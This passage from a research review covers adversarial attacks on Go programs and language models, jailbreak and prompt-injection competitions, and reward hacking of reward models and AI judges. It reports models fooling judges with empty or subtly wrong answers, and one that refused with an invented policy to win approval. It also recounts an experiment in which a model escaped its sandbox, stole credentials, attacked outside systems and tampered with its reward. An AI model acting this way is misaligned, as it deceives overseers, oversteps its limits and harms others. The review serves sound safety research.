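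Without further training, the adversary won much less often against two other strong programs, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. These figures understate how widespread the weakness was, because the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. The team's Go player, using the attack by hand, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones. Other people have since used the attack to beat several more programs.

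The Go program KataGo should have been hard to exploit. Training a Go program is entirely about resisting an opponent, whereas a chatbot's developer has many other aims. An attacker can only place a stone or pass on each turn. KataGo also plays far better than any person, and its search checks the network's initial evaluations. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these flaws.

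### Three attempts to repair it

The cyclic attack gave defenders a specific weakness to fix, one simple enough to explain to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to fix it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence, starting a small share of the practice games from cyclic positions (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent). The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the new program, its win rate rose to 92%, using only 8% as much computing as the defence. Another descendant of the original adversary won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. A third adversary used an unrelated trick, inducing KataGo to give up two stones for a one-stone recapture that was illegal under a rule against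 repeating earlier positions. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, with 26% as much computing as KataGo. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. After the arms race, attacks on a deeply searching KataGo therefore took more computing but were still possible.

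For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suspected that such a network evaluates a group's safety locally and so misjudges large rings. The new program reached the level of top human players, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

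That result rules out the convolutional network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be responsible, since a program that trains only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. If so, language models might not have this weakness, because they learn from hugely varied human writing. The attackers could also play as many games as they liked against an unchanging opponent without being banned, which a company serving a chatbot need not allow.

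The Go results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still make disastrous mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Every defence stopped the attacks it had been trained on but failed against variations that look almost the same to a person. However, results from a single program cannot show whether the gap between average and worst-case performance grows or shrinks as systems improve.

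### Three possible slopes

Researchers can test whether more capable systems are harder to exploit by measuring robustness in systems of many sizes and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, as they already do for capability. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* set out three possibilities. If robustness improves more slowly than capability, the gap between them widens. If they improve at the same rate, the gap stays the same, and if robustness improves faster, the gap closes.

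One can also compare what the two sides spend. Suppose a defender spends $D$ on making a model resistant and an attacker must then spend $A$ to reach some fixed success rate. A common form for such a relationship is

$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $s$ is the slope of the line when both amounts are plotted on logarithmic scales. Doubling the defence multiplies the attacker's cost by $2^s$. Imagine that a million dollars of defence forces an attacker to spend $1,000, and that the defender then doubles the budget ten times, to about a billion dollars.

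| Slope $s$ | Effect of one doubling on the attacker's cost | Attacker's cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | $32,000 |
| 1 | 2 times | $1.02 million |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | $32.8 million |

With a slope below 1, the attacker's cost lags further behind the defender's as both rise. Even so, $32,000 would deter many people who could afford $1,000.

### Larger language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured these slopes. Most of their experiments used models trained to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The models came from two families and ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. The attacks added a short string of text to each input, and most searched for the string that did the most damage.

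Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. On a task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference.

Training on attacked examples worked far better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of protection, but they used more computing in total because each example took more to process.

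For every model size the slope was below 1, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. But the curves for larger models were higher, so attackers needed more compute against the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, defenders of very large models would eventually have the advantage. That conclusion depends on the trend holding well beyond the models they tested, and on attackers using the kind of attack the defender trained against. The larger models kept most of their protection when the researchers moved the harmful string from the end of the text to a point nine tenths of the way through, but no model reliably did when they moved it to the beginning.

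A newer experiment suggests that greater model size mostly hinders attacks that need a lot of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations needed to jailbreak three versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on half of a set of harmful requests. From the smallest version (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (7 billion), the count rose by a factor of 20 for an attack that uses the model's internals to calculate a harmful string, but by a factor of only 2.8 for one that puts the request into ready-made templates.

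Even the twentyfold increase overstates how much better the larger model resists attack. That model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes roughly 14 times as much arithmetic, regardless of how well the model resists. Success rates within ten steps are a better measure of resistance. They fell from 99% to 73% for the calculated attack but only from 99% to 94% for the templates, which an attacker with a choice would use.

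Some training that makes a model more useful can make it easier to exploit. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers published each stage. The templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example answers, and on 90% after two further stages of training.

### A ceiling for image models

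In image classification, researchers have studied robustness for longer and can state exactly what an attacker may do. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best classifiers correctly label nearly 100% of the unaltered photographs, but when attackers could change each pixel slightly, the record before this paper was 71%.

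The researchers trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of artificial image data and fitted the loss, which measures error, to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, is a floor that no increase in size can lower, though better images can. The fitted curve helped the researchers divide their computing more efficiently between model size and data, and they raised the record to 74%.

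It also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Robustness on this task improves with scale, but too slowly for scale alone to be a practical solution.

The ceiling is partly due to a flaw in the test, because some attacks change a photograph so much that its original label becomes wrong. For example, a photograph labelled "horse" may no longer look like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered photographs that had fooled their best classifier, and the results suggested that people would also score about 90% under attack. A classifier that reached 90% would therefore match human performance, and its remaining errors would be little evidence about its security.

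### More time to reason

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it use more computation on each one. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, much as KataGo searches before it moves. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protected two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against attacks. They did not train the models against the attacks, so any benefit came from reasoning alone.

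In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which an attacker used to try to make it answer 42 or add one to the right answer. For an attack of any given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough. Longer reasoning also makes ordinary answers more accurate, whereas most defences make them less accurate, but it takes more time and money.

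The gain was smaller against human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the average did not rise steadily between them.

Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker rewrote harmful requests until an answer no longer plainly broke OpenAI's policy, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law more reliably but not to fix a vague one. They regard these cases as gaps in the policy rather than failures of robustness. That distinction does little to help a company prevent misuse, because many dangerous requests also have innocent uses.

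Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. One prompt made the models cut their reasoning short, which left o1-mini in particular more vulnerable. In other cases, the models got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning, and attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. A monitor can at least detect unusually short or long reasoning.

Researchers outside OpenAI found a similar pattern in open models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed.

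The benefit of longer reasoning can reverse if attackers can read the reasoning, as some services allow. Longer reasoning has more places where a secret or a forbidden detail might slip out, even if the final answer is safe. When Wu and colleagues counted a planted instruction as successful if it affected the reasoning, one model's resistance fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim, because a password is lost once it appears in the reasoning, while an instruction that the model considers and then rejects may do no harm.

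Reasoning also cannot make up for information that was wrong from the start. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), Claude classified attacked images using descriptions written by a second model, which the attack could fool. Giving Claude more time to reason did not improve the results. KataGo's search had a similar limitation because it relied at every step on a network that misjudged rings of stones.

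### Effort or capability

Davies of the AI Security Institute has argued that recent progress in resisting jailbreaks has so far come more from effort and investment than from smarter models, although some people had expected models to become too perceptive to jailbreak. Davies cited a chart from a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan. Models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge were somewhat harder to attack, but the difference was much smaller than the fortyfold rise in the time the institute's experts needed to jailbreak models.

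*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly harder to attack. Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar abilities but differed substantially in robustness. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini's robustness.

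*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a later competition, which collected 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the model's final reply. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference between two highly capable models. Gemini was also one of only three models tested with reasoning switched on. The rates are rough because participants chose their own targets and varied in skill. The models are no longer current, and Gray Swan had repeated the competition several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

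Small open models of similar size also vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 62% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters but only 17% to 18% of the time against two Llama models with 8 billion. Larger models tended to be more resistant across all seven tested, but with so few models, the trend could be due to chance.

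The best evidence against Davies comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used language models as attackers, after removing the safety training that would have made them refuse, and tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They measured the capability of both with the same multiple-choice exam. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. The gap between the two mattered most, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers, whose ability stays roughly fixed, will become less and less effective.

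These results need not contradict the competition data, because most of the attackers were weaker than the best targets, while the competitions attracted skilled people. But it is hard to tell from these results why the stronger targets resisted, because newer models usually have both higher exam scores and more safety training, and companies do not publish how much they spend on safety training. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. The forecast about people also uses an exam score to represent a human attacker's skill, although real attackers can work in teams and use AI tools.

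The clearest way to separate the two causes is to hold capability constant, as the institute did when its experts attacked a single model. They took about thirty times as long to break its safeguards on biological misuse as those on other subjects. Since the model was the same, the difference must have come mainly from where the company had concentrated its protection.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more recent example of targeted effort. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker, and the model resisted prompt injection much better than GPT-5.1 in every reported test. GPT-5.6 also differed from GPT-5.1 in other ways, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from training against the attacker.

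Davies's view therefore fits the evidence better than the hope that capable models will become secure by themselves, but efforts to protect a model may still work better when the model is more capable. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks and coped better when an attack changed slightly. Attackers benefit from stronger models too. If the capability gap between attacker and target matters as much as Panfilov and colleagues found, a model that is hard to break at release will become easier to break as more capable models become available to attack it.

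## How a system in training exploits the models that judge it

The attackers discussed so far have been people, or programs that people aimed at a target. Developers put similar pressure on a model when they train another model to earn high scores from it, because training tends to find the judging model's mistakes. This was FAR.AI's main worry in 2023.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

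A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives every answer a score $r$, and developers train it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the main system writes several answers to each of many new prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training then adjusts the main system's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with new answers.

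Suppose the reward model overrates answers that end with a confident summary, and one in a hundred of the main system's answers ends that way. Those answers score well, so the next version of the system writes slightly more of them, and these earn more reward in turn. People don't rate the new answers, so the procedure reinforces an overrated answer just as it would a good one.

Many developers now use an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade answers, instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and Yu, 2025) found that many kinds of AI judges, including large general-purpose models, could accept nearly empty answers as correct. One such answer contained only the words "Thought process:".

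A judge may have many flaws that the system never finds during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict which flaw the system would exploit first by multiplying how often it produces a pattern before training by how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Each of their training steps used 256 answers to mathematics problems. If 1% of answers follow a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time, the pattern earns about 1.5 rewards per step. If 4% follow a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 30% of the time, that pattern earns about 3.1, so the system should exploit it sooner.

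Twelve of the 36 main training runs led to exploitation, and in all 12 the system first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs. One judge was a specialised version of another and graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%). But when trained on hard problems, the system exploited the specialised judge in all three runs and the original in only one, because the specialised judge accepted a lone curly bracket on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. Average accuracy predicted poorly how well a judge would withstand training, as it does for models that face human attackers.

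Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training procedure compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, so a trick that the judge accepts is reinforced most strongly when the other seven answers fail. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. This is a problem for developers because they have the most to gain from training on problems that a model usually fails.

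Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in their small model beforehand, because it hardly ever produced them by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers). Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment therefore helps explain which flaw the model finds first in training, but we can't use it to estimate how often hacking arises naturally.

### Which alignment methods are most exposed

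Reward models are only one kind of helper. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates five families of methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. Ability depends on how much compute the main system can use and how much it can learn about the helper. Incentive depends mostly on whether the main system's training reward is based on the helper's evaluation. The ratings are subjective judgements.

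| Method | How it works | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a reward model | A model of human judgement scores the main system's answers, and training raises the scores | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | AI assistants help people judge work that is too difficult to judge unaided, for instance by debating it | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The main system learns to copy examples of human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
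| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | A model that imitates people answers hard questions with help from copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the combined answers | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Other models or programs test the main system for bad behaviour or inspect its internal workings | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight gets the same rating as an ordinary reward model because training still rewards the main system for winning its overseer's approval. The AI assistants that help people judge the system's output should make those people harder to fool, but the assistants can be exploited too.

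Imitation learning is safer because it rewards a close match to the examples rather than a judge's approval. The nearest thing to reward hacking is memorising the examples, which is fairly harmless. But performance stops at roughly the human level. Iterated amplification is meant to get past that level without rewarding the model for fooling a judge. The model that writes the questions even has an incentive to avoid wording that would confuse the copies of itself that answer them. But it is well placed to exploit those copies, since they share its weaknesses, and one corrupted answer could spoil every later answer built on it.

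Auditing tools carry less risk if developers use them only to check a finished system. But a company that has spent heavily on training will probably respond to a failed check by changing something and trying again, rather than discarding the result. If every try produces a bad system and the audit has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, a developer who keeps retraining until a system passes has a 65% chance of getting a bad one through within ten tries.

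### The rise and fall of true reward

Researchers can measure how much harm a flawed reward model does by comparing its scores with human judgements, but collecting enough judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against these smaller reward models and tracked the larger model's score, which they called the gold reward.

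They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored nearly four times as high even though its gold reward was much lower. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

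Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far a model had moved from its starting point. Let $\pi(y)$ be the optimised model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ the starting model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

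It is zero if nothing has changed. If the optimised model's answers are all $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as they were at the start, it is 1. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as positive constants fitted separately for each method, the average gold reward $R$, measured from the starting model's level, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

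Both rise and then fall. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

If optimisation continues past the peak, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at $e$ times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

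For best-of-n with illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$. This distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers according to the formula $\mathrm{KL}=\log n-(n-1)/n$. Sixteen answers already achieve 79% of the peak gain. With 60,000 answers the gold reward falls to 1.16, and it would take about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. In this example, best-of-n would run out of compute long before it did serious damage. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced.

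Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation before the gold reward fell. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

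Gao and colleagues think the gold reward fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training examples, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores and continues to do so when the answers are far too long. Small random errors unrelated to quality can't easily explain the fall. With such errors, some answers would score well by luck, but choosing the top-scoring answers would still keep raising the gold reward.

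The study left out two dangers. Real reward models learn from people, who sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, whereas the study's gold model was correct by definition. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and the researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Convincing wrong answers

Researchers have since found the same pattern with AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with rewards from judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. After a model with half a billion parameters trained against a judge with 3 billion, the judge approved 91% of its answers to new problems, up from 57%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a judge of 1 billion parameters, approval reached 100% and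 accuracy fell to 2%.

Most of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with a mistake, rather than brackets or empty phrases. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A person skimming the solution might well have missed the error too.

Wang found that training fooled larger judges less than smaller ones from the same family. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, the small model's accuracy stayed at 33%, but the judge's approval still rose from 47% to 58%. Judges of similar size from different families varied widely, so size alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge.

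A judge that reasons before it gives a score may be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) compared judges that reasoned with judges that didn't, using a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. Training against the judges that didn't reason produced the pattern Gao had found, in which the judge's scores rose as the gold scores fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges received very high scores from both those judges and the gold standard.

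When the researchers read the answers, they found that one model had learned to refuse the request, cite a usage policy it had made up for the occasion, and then add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing portion of a popular benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several leading models.

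This result also weakens the earlier experiments somewhat. Gao and colleagues defined their large reward model's score as the truth, but a high score from a strong model isn't evidence of quality if the same trick works on both judges. Mathematics is a better test because researchers can check the answer without using a model.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Models that learn to write code or use tools can sometimes get a high score by interfering with the test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how models under growing pressure progress from exploiting a judge's biases to tampering with the software that runs the tests. Anthropic had earlier studied in a controlled setting how simple gaming of a task can develop into worse conduct.

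In a newer Anthropic experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's own production environments that they knew were hackable. An environment is a task together with the software that grades it. The researchers consider the result a plausible picture of what their normal training might have produced if they had put less effort into preventing and detecting reward hacking.

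The model learned to cheat on its training tasks, and it also behaved badly in tests outside training. In simulated hacking exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, the model was told that it had real internet access and was not permitted to target anything outside the exercise. It attacked an outside system anyway, after describing that system as real. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

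The model never launched an unauthorised attack before this training, so training on hackable tasks probably caused its later attacks. The researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking may have contributed to real incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside systems.

The model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader, or no way to earn a high score by misbehaving. The team found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. These findings are reassuring about the model's aims, but such a model would be hard to detect, because this one passed most ordinary tests of alignment. The researchers had selected tasks with known flaws, so the experiment shows what heavy reward hacking can lead to, not how common reward hacking is in normal training.

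### Is fresh human feedback enough?

In the forum discussion of FAR.AI's 2023 post, a critic argued that poor robustness in a reward model mainly increases the amount of data needed to train it. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the main system currently gives, and developers can keep it that way by regularly asking people to judge new answers and updating it. If the main system finds a flaw in the reward model, the resulting bad answers appear in the next batch, people mark them down, and the reward model improves. A less robust reward model needs more rounds of correction, but larger models seemed to learn from fewer examples, so the critic expected the amount of data needed to fall. The argument assumes that people can recognise a bad answer, which the critic regarded as a separate problem.

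The critic also doubted that a hacked reward model would be dangerous, arguing that the hacking would make the product somewhat worse and that companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix the flaw. The critic expected the flaw to show up early because exploiting it doesn't take much intelligence.

Gleave agreed that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, but thought it might take an enormous number of them. If people must correct most exploits one by one, the amount of feedback needed could grow exponentially. Gleave also pointed out that researchers had deliberately trained models on attacks for years without making them secure, and saw no reason why doing so by accident should work better.

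Part of the disagreement was about what future training will involve. Gleave suggested that feedback had worked well so far because it mostly brought out abilities that a model had already learned from human writing. To teach a model to do something better than any person, developers would need far more training steps, and people might not be able to give feedback fast enough to stop the hacking.

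Gao and colleagues had already estimated what fresh feedback would achieve. Suppose developers retrain the reward model $k$ times, and the main system covers a distance $d/k$ in each round. The total gain is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

For a fixed total distance, the extra rounds add $\beta d\log k$. If developers also let the main system move further, the same calculation as before makes both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak $k$ times as large. Ten rounds of feedback would then allow ten times the improvement, which strongly supports the critic's position. But the formula assumes that each new reward model judges the system's new behaviour as accurately as the first one judged its behaviour at the start, and the researchers expected the formula to fail when the steps became too small. Much of the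 disagreement between Gleave and the critic was about whether the reward models would stay accurate.

A fixed set of feedback is far less effective. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only about 41%. Further optimisation without more data eventually achieves nothing or does harm. Their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted this form well. The theorem applies to comparisons chosen in advance, and Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when developers choose new ones as training proceeds. The exponential cost that Gleave feared is therefore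 real for a fixed dataset, and the critic's argument depends on the feedback being fresh.

The experiments with planted patterns make it easier to judge how quickly human feedback must arrive. Lyu and colleagues found that a pattern took hold after it earned between 234 and 804 rewards. If people had reviewed a random 1% of those answers, they would have seen only about two to eight examples before then. That might be enough for a reward model that generalises well from a few corrections, but otherwise the feedback would come too late.

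Fixing one flaw may also just expose another. In four further runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one of the patterns, as a developer might after noticing it. Each time, the system learned to exploit a different pattern, and the researchers' method had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs.

The critic also mentioned direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main system directly on human comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to hack. Gleave guessed correctly that the problem would persist in a less visible form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

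Gleave worried that if training ever rewards a model for acting against its developers' interests, the harm could last, because the reward strengthens whatever part of the model produced that behaviour. Penalising the behaviour later might remove that part or only train it to deceive the developers better. The critic thought such failures would be benign.

Anthropic's experiment with hackable tasks counts against the critic's view, because rewarding cheating also led to serious misconduct. But the experiment did not test what happens when developers later penalise the cheating, and its tasks had exploitable grading, which differs somewhat from a reward model that scores gibberish highly. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking models are notably safer than "classic schemers", which secretly pursue a common long-term goal, because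 different instances of a reward-seeking model generally have different goals. It still expects reward-seeking models to pose an enormous risk if they become far more capable than people.

### Training methods that tolerate a flawed judge

Gleave doubted that anyone would make reward models fully robust, and was most interested in training methods that don't need them to be. The most common one is a KL penalty, which subtracts points as the main system moves away from its starting model. With $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty, training maximises

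$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

A KL penalty keeps the main system close to its starting model, which discourages it from drifting to strange answers that the reward model never learned to judge. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. It did not increase the gold reward available at a given distance from the starting model, though they cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues also found no benefit from a KL penalty. Developers still have to decide how far to take training, and staying close to the starting model is little help if that model already has harmful tendencies.

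Best-of-n sampling limits optimisation more directly. If the starting model gives some disastrous answer once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 16 raises the chance to at most 16 in a million, however highly the reward model scores that answer. A quantilizer gives a similar guarantee by choosing at random from the top-rated share of the actions an imitating model would take. If it chooses from the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the imitating model. Both methods are only as safe as the model they sample from, and both limit how much the system can improve.

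Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n achieved its gains while staying much closer to the starting model than reinforcement learning did. For a given increase in the small reward model's score, the two methods produced broadly similar gold rewards, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The main drawback of best-of-n is that every reply takes $n$ times as much computation. The 2023 post suggests training a model to imitate the selected answers, so that it has to generate only one answer per prompt.

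Another approach restricts the directions in which training can change a model's parameters. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, noticed that parameters changed direction much more in training runs that led to reward hacking than in clean runs. They limited each update to directions found in clean training. On mathematics tasks, this delayed hacking and better preserved the model's performance.

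Developers can also help the judge through debate, in which a critic argues against the main system's answer before the judge decides. The critic earns reward when the answer loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to write the answers and to criticize them, with a weaker model as the judge. Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy on difficult mathematics problems fell from a peak of 72.6%. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

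This is encouraging for a method that FAR.AI rated as high risk, but early trials also confirmed the reason for the rating. The critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting the critic to 150 words. They think systems trained for debate will probably learn to hack the judge without such restrictions, but they acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a real error.

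To address Gleave's worry about lasting harm, developers could save a copy of the main system, called a checkpoint, before training it against the current reward model. They would ask people about the resulting answers and update the reward model. They would then discard the trained system and retrain from the checkpoint with the improved reward model, repeating the process until people approved of the answers. The version they kept would never have earned reward for the bad behaviour that people had caught. This method allows each trick to fool the judge once, as long as the same trick does not work again. A stage that took five attempts would need about five times the computing, and Gleave suggested treating the extra computing as a measure of the robustness tax. The critic saw no important safety benefit beyond what ordinary feedback provides, which follows if hacking does no lasting harm.

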